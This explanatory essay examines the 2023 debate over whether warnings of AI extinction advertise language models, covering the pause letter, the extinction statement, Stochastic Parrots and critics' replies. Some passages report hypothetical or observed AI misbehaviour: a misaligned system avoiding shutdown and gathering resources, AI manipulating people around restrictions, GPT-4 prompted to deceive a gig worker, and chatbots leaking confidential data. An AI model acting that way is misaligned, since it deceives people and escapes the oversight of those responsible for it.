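# Are Warnings of AI Doom a Form of Advertising? The AI Ethics Critique and the Replies to It

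## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the critics of language models

In the spring of 2023, two non-profit organisations published warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic damage to humanity. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to halt their largest training runs for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Well-known AI researchers signed both, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. Several scholars of AI ethics, including the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the sociologist Alex Hanna, replied that such warnings advertise language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by exaggerating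 their abilities. Researchers who study catastrophic risk reject the charge.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software designer Stephen Wolfram (2023) explains that ChatGPT's task is to find a "reasonable continuation" of the text it has so far, meaning what people would be likely to write next, judging by billions of web pages. The program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary rather than looking the passage up in a store of documents, since most passages are new.

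Given the words "The nurse checked the patient's", a language model might assign a probability of 0.40 to "pulse", 0.25 to "temperature" and 0.20 to "chart", and spread the remaining 0.15 over thousands of other words (these numbers are invented). It then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, so "pulse" would come up about forty times in a hundred runs. If it draws "pulse", the model adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. If "and" now has a probability of 0.50, the chance of getting "pulse and" from the original words was 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The model writes a whole essay by repeating these steps, one token at a time.

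Training determines the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. The developers' software hides the next word of a real passage, has the model predict it, and measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true word. If the true word was "chart" and the model gave it a probability of 0.20, the error is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The software then changes the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that "chart" gets a slightly higher probability next time, say 0.22, which lowers the error to about 1.51. Developers repeat this over billions of passages.

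Most developers then add training by reward. The model writes several answers to the same question, and human raters or an automatic check score them. Suppose the question is 17 × 6, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts give 102. The average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the software makes every token in the two right attempts more probable, in proportion to their margin over the average (0.75), and every token in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their shortfall (0.25). The finished model still produces text token by token, but its probabilities now lean towards whatever scored well instead of estimating what a person would write next. Gains in ability increasingly come from such work after the initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment.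 People disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding.

### *Stochastic Parrots* and the departures from Google

The critics' best-known text, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, is older than ChatGPT. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The largest had grown from 340 million parameters in 2019 to 1.57 trillion in early 2021, and they thought too few people had considered the risks.

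The critics of language models began with energy use. An earlier study had estimated that training a single model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure came from an automated search for the best design, which used an unusually large amount of computing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) noted that the same study estimated 1,438 pounds, or about 0.65 tonnes, for BERT, a model that Google used in its search engine.

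Bender and colleagues' second concern was the training data. A very large collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI had gathered the data for its model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Another company's data set left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, a filter that also removes pages by and for gay and transgender people. Nobody can properly document a collection that large, so nobody can be held accountable for its contents. They wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

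"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument about meaning. The paper argues that language pairs form with meaning, but a model is trained only on form. The model strings together word sequences according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Stochastic means governed by chance, as in the random draw between "pulse" and "chart". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to assuming that somebody wrote a sentence and meant it. The harms the paper warns of follow from that habit. Extremists could fill a message board with invented sympathisers. Fluent mistranslations could mislead the police, as happened when Israeli officers arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". In each case, no person is accountable for the text. The paper also complained of "hype"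 that misled the public and researchers about what these models could do, two years before its authors made the same complaint about the pause letter.

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together when they worked on the paper, and Gebru lost her job over it. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told her to retract it. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply to the objections, and that Kacholia responded only by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, though Google required two weeks,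 and that they had ignored newer research on saving energy and reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru then said she would leave unless Google met her demands, which included the names of everyone the reviewers had consulted, and Google accepted "her decision to resign".

Gebru says that Google fired her. Both sides agree that she set conditions and offered to leave if Google refused them. Fortune (2020) reported that she had proposed to leave after a transition period, but Google ended her employment immediately. It cited an email in which she had told colleagues on an internal list to stop writing diversity documents because nothing came of them. She announced her exit on 2 December 2020. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against it.

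Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The company accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). The published paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides from September 2021, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, give the name as Margaret Mitchell and credit three contributors who are not on the author list.

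### Ethics critics and safety researchers

Before 2023, the ethics critics who became prominent in this history mostly studied systems already in use. Gebru was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time and hardly ever erred on white men. She had also developed ways of documenting and auditing AI models, and had co-founded Black in AI, an organisation for Black researchers. Mitchell had worked on bias in machine learning and, according to ZDNet's *Google fires top ethical AI expert Margaret Mitchell*, on language models for images. Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and a colleague had argued that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. Hanna had worked on Google's Ethical AI team and later joined the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving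 Google.

Safety researchers had mostly studied systems that did not yet exist. Their work centres on superintelligence and existential risk. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks; the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in a book of that name. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A nuclear accident that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could recover and choose differently.

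The usual argument connecting the two concepts is that training shapes what a system does in the situations its developers test, but leaves open what aims it will pursue in others. A capable system whose aims differ from its makers' would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any aim. If it also planned and persuaded better than people, they might be unable to stop it or correct the mistake later. Before 2023, safety researchers had tried to make this argument precise and had looked for training methods that give a system the aims its developers intend, a problem they call alignment. Some worked at universities or non-profits, and others at AI companies, including DeepMind.

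### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute had belonged to this second world since 2014, when it was founded to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The Musk Foundation was a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it.

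In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) the institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Research on less powerful systems and the use of existing products could continue. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to agree on safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted regulators for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

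The pause letter mixed the concerns of AI ethics critics with those of people who warn of extinction. It asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all the jobs. It also asked whether they should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

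Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability AI, which makes image generators. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about language models, also signed. The institute's list of prominent names includes three DeepMind researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Some of the early signatures were false because pranksters had added names before the institute had a way to check them.

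Sources differ on when the letter came out. The institute's own copy is dated 22 March 2023, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, used that date in an anniversary post, *The Pause Letter* (2024). But Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, say it was published on Tuesday 28 March, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the institute Bengio founded, says he signed on the 29th. The likely explanation is in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which say the letter was under embargo and somebody shared it on social media too early. If so, 22 March is the date of the document, and the public first saw it on 28 or 29 March.

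The institute opened the letter by writing that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and cited twelve works in a footnote. The list is alphabetical, so *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* comes first, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The citation was odd because Bender and her co-authors had traced the serious risks they described to people who mistake a text predictor for something intelligent. They published their objection on 31 March.

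### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, released its statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no measures or dates. In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and they wanted to open up discussion.

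The extinction statement was modest enough that it could attract people who would never have signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did executives from Microsoft. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. No leader of Meta had signed when the center issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center wrote there that the extinction risk came from "advanced, future AI systems" and that the harm AI already does needs attention too. The list of signatories was striking to anyone who suspected a sales pitch, because some of the people warning of extinction were also selling AI.

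### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already coined a word for that suspicion, "criti-hype", in a February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. He meant criticism that draws on hype and adds to it, because the critic accepts the seller's account of how powerful a technology is but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Social media was a main example, and Vice added biogenetics and AI when it introduced the idea to its audience. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks on Meta. Meta's founder tells investors that the company can all but control what people buy, so a critic who denounces it for controlling minds repeats its sales pitch. Vinsel was writing about his fellow academics more than company executives.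 In 2024 he was still complaining, according to NEPC's summary in *Start Where the Pain Is*, that scholars who decry the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet, and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now.

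## What the critics wrote in 2023

Emily Bender was among the first to answer the pause letter, going through it passage by passage on Twitter and Medium within two days of its publication. On 30 March, Rehm (2023) recommended her commentary to a web-standards mailing list and called the letter "nothing but hype". Over the next five months, she and other critics also answered the extinction statement and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI. The critics all wanted governments to deal with the harm AI was already doing, but they differed a good deal in how much of the long-term worry they accepted.

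### Bender's rundown of the pause letter

Bender objected to the citation of *Stochastic Parrots*. The paper was about large language models, she replied, not a hypothetical system with "human-competitive intelligence". She agreed that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but wrote that nobody had developed a "digital mind" or was in the process of developing one. The risks, she wrote, had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". She and her co-authors feared that people would use the models to concentrate power and reproduce oppression, and that the models would pollute the supply of information and waste energy.

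The Future of Life Institute wrote in the letter that not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. Bender answered that OpenAI could control ChatGPT by not offering it to the public as an easy source of "non-information". This changes the subject, because the institute meant control over what a running system does. Still, her answer points to a gap in the letter, which called for a halt only to the training of stronger models and so would have left ChatGPT available during the six months. Bender granted that researchers had many open questions about how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, but she thought they would be much better placed to answer them if the companies disclosed their training data, model designs and training methods.

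Bender was glad that the institute had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda. She called the questions that followed, about jobs, nonhuman minds and losing control of civilisation, "just unhinged #AIhype, helping those building this stuff sell it". Her rundown contains almost nothing else on the advertising charge. She named no customer or investor won over by such a warning, so her remark is a judgement about the letter's language and whom it flatters.

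She supported several of the institute's proposals. She wanted the law to require watermarks, and she thought people should always be able to tell when text, images or voices are synthetic. She also supported liability but objected to the phrase "AI-caused harm", because people decide to deploy these systems and liability should clearly rest with them and their companies. She wanted public research money to go to fields outside computer science that study the effects of AI, ahead of technical safety research. She considered the institute's term "aligned" a codeword for fantasies about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any task. She advised policymakers to listen instead to scholars such as Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble, and to others who study how companies and governments use technology to gain power.

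### Present versions of the same risks

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in AI Snake Oil when the institute's letter had just over 1,000 signatures. They agreed with the institute that misinformation, effects on work and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they complained that in each case it had picked a speculative version of the problem and passed over one that was already hurting people.

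On misinformation, Kapoor and Narayanan thought the institute was wrong to worry about floods of propaganda. Writing false text is easy, and the hard part for a propagandist is getting people to see it. Open models capable of this had been around for a while, and they had seen no prominent campaign that used them. They worried more about ordinary users who trust an answer because a computer produced it. The news site CNET had drafted 77 articles of financial advice with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan disagreed here with Bender, who had welcomed the question about propaganda.

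Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that AI would put an end to work. OpenAI had publicised GPT-4's scores on the bar exam and a medical licensing exam, but scores on tests designed for people are weak evidence of how useful a model is in a real job. They expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies. Makers of image generators had already used artists' work without payment or credit, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. A pause in AI development would do nothing for either group. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

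On safety, they wrote that worries about losing control of AI had diverted resources from security, even though existing models were already vulnerable to attack. Users had got nearly every chatbot to leak confidential details. If people gave such programs access to their accounts, a hacker could use them to steal personal data or spread a worm across the internet.

Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter criti-hype, Vinsel's word, because the institute criticised OpenAI's carelessness while taking the company's claims about GPT-4 at face value. They also described a benefit to the companies that has little to do with publicity. If everybody believes a model is dangerous, its maker has an excuse to keep the details secret, which makes it harder for outside researchers to look for flaws. This argument has better support than Bender's remark about sales, because OpenAI itself had given the danger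 of malicious use as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

Some critics doubted that a pause could contain the technology. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, and a compressed model derived from Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. These critics preferred rules like those for product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application. The laptop example is evidence that existing models are hard to contain, but it is a weaker argument against the pause, which covered only training runs beyond GPT-4 that few companies could afford in 2023.

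In the newsletter, both men recognised a need to think about long-term risk. Techdirt quotes Narayanan calling the letter's questions about the replacement of humanity "nonsense" and "ridiculous". It also quotes a tweet in which he granted that these were "valid long-term concerns", but said people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to draw attention away from present harms. He thus alleged that the distraction was deliberate, whereas the newsletter described it only as an effect.

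### The statement of 31 March

In their joint reply to the letter, Gebru and colleagues named three harms that they said the institute had ignored. The first was that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that enriched a handful of firms. The second was the spread of synthetic media, which reproduced oppression and made information less trustworthy. The third was that a few people were accumulating power, which worsened existing inequalities.

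Gebru and colleagues wrote that the institute's letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". This is fair about the exploited workers and the data, which the institute did not mention. It is too strong about synthetic media, because the institute had asked for watermarking, a proposal Gebru and colleagues praised in the same paragraph. They agreed with the institute that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI, but added that academics should not make them either, since many in the field depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for the people AI systems affect most, such as artists, gig workers, immigrants facing "digital border walls" and workers who developed post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output.

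Their main argument, carried over from *Stochastic Parrots*, was that talk of powerful digital minds leads readers to trust a program's text too easily and to blame the machine when something goes wrong. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Gebru was blunter in an interview with the Guardian that May. Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*, quotes her as saying that imagining language models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool". She said this lets builders plead that the tool is very powerful and that nobody knows what it will do, and she answered them, "it's you that's the problem".

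They mostly wanted regulators to require disclosure. Companies would have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, document and publish their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products put out. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) endorsed the statement on 3 April and asked governments for regulation grounded in people's rights instead of more industry self-regulation.

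Gebru and colleagues also attacked the institute's outlook, calling it a longtermist organisation. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They associated the institute with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. None of that appears in the letter, so this criticism is about the organisation and its motives. They also found a bad mistake in the letter itself, where a footnote listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. They replied that eugenics is a real and harmful practice that continues today.

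### The organisers' answers

Reuters put some of these complaints to the institute. Four of the experts it had cited were unhappy: Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the institute treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted priorities that benefited its own supporters. Her co-author Bender had named a slightly different beneficiary of the letter, the people building AI. Dori-Hacohen had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She accepted the link between AI and existential risk but said that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make such risks worse.

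Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorsed the letter or that the institute endorsed everything they thought. This answers the complaint directly but weakly, because Bender had objected to the sentence in question, the one about "human-competitive intelligence". His defence would have worked if the institute had written only that AI can pose profound risks to society, which all four complainants believed. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the institute had also cited, stood by the letter.

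Tegmark also faced the opposite suspicion, that Elon Musk had backed the letter to slow down OpenAI, a competitor. He called this "quite hilarious" and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. This suspicion is hard to reconcile with the one that the letter promoted OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), also published on 31 March, took up several of the critics' points without naming the critics. Asked whether the letter fuelled hype, the institute's staff answered that current systems were already human-competitive at many tasks. They said they assumed AGI was possible and nearer than many people expected, but allowed that they might be wrong. For readers who still thought AGI was hype, they gave examples of risks that did not depend on it. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could design biochemical weapons. OpenAI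 had reported that a user could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. A news report had described a suicide after a "conversation" with a chatbot.

The staff also answered Mitchell's question. They wrote that most researchers treated the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. They listed discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and damage to workers as harms that AI was already causing, and said that work on these and on AGI was not "mutually exclusive". They had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. In this companion document, which far fewer people will have read, the organisers accepted most of the critics' list of harms but did not accept that they had exaggerated what AI could do.

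### Hinton's comparison

Hinton left Google that spring after a decade there. On 2 May he told Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) that a system much smarter than people would have learned manipulation from them, and would find ways around any restrictions because it would know how to program. Tapper then brought up whistleblowers who had warned about AI, naming only Gebru, and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind them. Hinton answered that they had "rather different concerns from mine", and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also said it was easier to speak out after leaving a company.

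Mitchell's reply appeared the next day in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023). She said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out from his position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. She listed discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography of women as harms happening now, and said Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off", which she considered a privilege.

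Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. She says the company forced her out in 2019, although Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said she had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies or heard him support colleagues when Google punished them. She found it "stunning" that anyone could say the harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential. She took the remark to mean that these harms were not existential to Hinton, a rich man with money in AI start-ups.

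Hinton and Whittaker disagree partly because they use the word "existential" differently. Hinton meant a threat to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker meant a threat to somebody's life or livelihood. Both can be right, because a wrongful arrest may ruin the person arrested without endangering the species. But they also disagree in substance about whether machines could take over. Whittaker said she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", which does not address Hinton's argument, since a system could manipulate people without being conscious. She also replied that people can still unplug the servers, which is a relevant objection. Hinton had an answer to that in a talk reported by O'Brien, where he said that machines that cannot pull levers themselves can "get us to pull levers".

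Whittaker was right that Hinton had money in AI. One of his investments was in Cohere, a company that makes language models. But even if his warnings were advertising for Cohere, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, did not want them. He told O'Brien that talk of models launching nuclear weapons was "not a productive discourse to have" and harmed practical policy work.

In August, Hinton repeated his ranking in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), saying that the possible replacement of humans by digital intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added, as he had not on CNN, that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently. He said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and had not commented on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. That explains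 his silence in 2020, but does not answer Mitchell's complaint that people who raised the alarm early had needed support from someone of his standing.

### Replies to the extinction statement

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI group fast.ai, and Narayanan replied to the extinction statement on the day of its release, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They conceded far more than Bender had. They called 2023 a leap forward in AI capabilities and accepted that this leap had perhaps made it more likely that some future system would "go rogue" and wipe out humanity. But they did not accept that reducing this risk was a global priority.

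Lazar and colleagues argued that people would misuse AI long before AI turned on people. A malicious or reckless person could use AI to do the same damage as a rogue system, and do it sooner. They thought the greatest danger was that those who control a technology use it to gain wealth and power, and that the executives who had signed the statement were in the best position to do so. Those executives had also called for regulation that would strengthen their control of the industry. Lazar and colleagues were wary of people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". In this version of the charge, a company uses the warning to gain power over regulation, whether or not the warning attracts customers.

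They also confronted the signatories with a choice. If the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If they believed the danger was some way off and required a scientific advance nobody could predict, more urgent risks should come first. The argument is awkward for the executives, who had not signed the pause letter and were still training new models, but less so for Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed both documents and so had already asked the laboratories to halt. An advance nobody can predict might also come early. The choice also leaves out people who expect the danger in ten or twenty years and think the preparation will take as long.

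Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risk to be part of the discussion without dominating it, and they supported precautions against dangers that had not yet appeared. They called for institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted anyone to build godlike AI, a question the Center for AI Safety had not raised.

Lazar also sat on the executive committee of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where Bender and her co-authors had presented *Stochastic Parrots* in 2021. In June 2023 the committee wrote in a short statement that research in its field had "long anticipated harmful impacts" from AI systems at every level of capability, such as algorithms denying people life-saving health care. The committee wrote that the tools to prevent such harm already existed and that policymakers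 should use them. It mentioned neither the pause letter nor extinction. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported over 150 signatories during the conference in Chicago, including Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both advised the White House on AI. The number of signatories later passed 250.

Gebru, Kapoor and Narayanan signed the conference's statement. So did at least five prominent signatories of the pause letter: Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Roman Yampolskiy. These five evidently saw no conflict between asking for a pause because of future systems and asking for action on present ones. The statement was easy for them to sign because it contained no criticism of anyone's warnings.

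Bender's name is not on the list, and she disliked the idea that AI safety and AI ethics were two halves of one field to reconcile. In a July post that OODA Loop reproduced, she objected to journalists who wrote of a "schism" between them and called the framing ahistorical. She saw some people making a lot of noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" and others working on harm that companies and governments were doing in AI's name.

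### The *Scientific American* essay and the "Sparks" paper

In August, Bender and Alex Hanna made their case to a general audience in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They opened with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, then added discrimination in housing and health care, as well as software that helps employers underpay their workers. They called ChatGPT and similar programs "text-synthesis machines" to deny that they understand or reason. They compared the programs to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to questions, because the user phrases the input as a question and treats the output as a reply.

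Hanna and Bender worried that synthetic text would spread like an oil spill until people could no longer find trustworthy sources or trust the ones they found. They also described how employers used the technology against workers. A company could lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the machine's output, and fear of this had helped set off that year's strikes by Hollywood actors and writers. Unlike Lazar and colleagues, who had wanted extreme risks to be part of the discussion, Hanna and Bender called the idea of machines destroying humanity a fantasy and told regulators not to fall for it.

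Hanna and Bender also attacked the evidence. They wrote that too many papers on AI come from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry funding. They called many of these papers "junk science" because other researchers cannot reproduce the results, trade secrecy protects them, and the tests do not measure what they are supposed to. Their main example was "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to have found intelligence in the output of GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, which Microsoft backed. Hanna and Bender argued that "AI doomers" then cite such papers to direct the world's attention to imaginary machines.

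The pause letter supports the critics' point about citations. The Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and cited two works in a footnote, the "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's own report on GPT-4. Bender noticed this in March, when she called the first a "speculative fiction novella" and the second ad copy. The institute had relied on OpenAI, which sold GPT-4, and its backer Microsoft for its central claim about present-day AI, although it was asking both companies to stop training stronger models.

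Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in PYMNTS's *Microsoft's 'General Artificial Intelligence' Claims Spark Debate*, also criticised the "Sparks" paper, calling it an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches". Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, said he was at first very sceptical of what the model seemed able to do, then became frustrated, annoyed and perhaps even afraid. In Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois said the paper showed "some interesting phenomena" before making "some really over-the-top claims", and warned that such praise encourages people to trust flawed systems.

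People who were not issuing warnings also cited "Sparks." On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna criticized an article co-written by Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook. The article claimed that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and it linked to "Sparks" in support. The same Microsoft paper was thus used to support both a call to halt AI development and a claim that AGI had largely arrived, which fits Vinsel's notion of criti-hype.

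Hanna and Bender had a similar complaint about OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems that were not in their training data. They said nobody could test this while OpenAI kept the data secret. Secrecy does make such claims hard to check, though testers can partly get around it by writing new problems after a model's training has ended. The objection was a good reason not to take OpenAI's word about GPT-4 in 2023. But an untested claim may still be true, so the objection could not establish Hanna and Bender's own assertion that language models have no ability to reason. It also did not apply to the extinction statement, whose organisers had cited no papers about GPT-4 and were worried about systems that nobody had yet built.

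## The argument that warnings of doom advertise AI

In March 2023 Bender wrote that the pause letter's questions about nonhuman minds help companies sell AI, but she did not explain how a frightening question turns into a sale. She supplied the missing link that November, in a thread addressed mainly to journalists. "Doomerism", the expectation that AI will bring catastrophe, suggests that the software is powerful, Bender wrote, "even magically so". If it could take over the world, "it must be something amazing". In full, the argument has five steps:

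1. Language models produce text and do nothing else.
2. A warning that AI may wipe out or replace humanity implies that such programs have a mind, or a power, that they lack.
3. People who hear the warning conclude that the product is formidable.
4. Customers, investors and officials act on that belief. Customers buy the product, investors fund its makers, and officials defer to them.
5. The warning therefore advertises the product, whatever the speaker meant by it.

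Researchers can test language models to study the factual question of whether they only produce text. Whether a warning implies anything about today's programs is a matter of interpretation, because the organisers of the extinction statement were talking about future systems and a reader has to supply the connection with ChatGPT. The claims about what audiences believe and do are also factual, but they are about people. A survey, an experiment or a company's sales records might settle them, though Bender's thread cites no such evidence.

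The conclusion is also an interpretation, because it depends on how broadly one uses the word "advertise". Police who warn that a batch of heroin is unusually strong may attract some buyers, but few people would say they were advertising it. Critics who call a sincere warning an advertisement mean that it has the effect of one.

Most of the argument would hold even if Bender were wrong about language models. If a model really could help to wipe out humanity, a warning about it would be true and would still make the product sound powerful. The claim that models only produce text adds the charge that the advertising is false.

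### A sentence from the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute asked in the pause letter whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The head of an insurance company might have read this in 2023 while deciding whether to pay for GPT-4 to answer customers' letters.

In Bender's view, GPT-4 only produces text and is neither a mind nor the beginning of one. But the letter that raises the question of nonhuman minds also asks laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, so the insurer takes GPT-4 for an early version of the minds that might replace her. The words "might" and "eventually" do little to prevent this, because she is wondering what kind of thing the program is, and the timing doesn't affect that. She concludes that a program that could lead to such minds can handle a complaint about a burst pipe.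 Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same inference as a joke, writing that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

So she buys a subscription, an investor who reads the same sentence buys shares in Microsoft, and a minister invites the head of OpenAI to advise on a new law. The letter has helped sell GPT-4, although its organisers wanted OpenAI to stop training new models.

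The insurer could also decide against using AI. The institute wrote in the same letter that not even the makers of these systems can reliably control them, and a company that answers its customers with an uncontrollable program may end up in court. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report in which it worries that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and pleads that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He accuses some AI companies of doing the same and calls it "doom trolling". His comparison is meant to show how absurd the companies' behaviour is, but it also raises a difficulty for the advertising argument, because such a report would discourage people from buying Ford's trucks.

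A defender of the argument can reply that the abilities people fear in AI, such as planning, persuading and writing code, are the ones customers pay for, whereas fire has nothing to do with what makes a truck useful. A warning could therefore plausibly attract some buyers. But it may frighten off more than it attracts, which would make it a poor advertisement.

### Four explanations of the warnings

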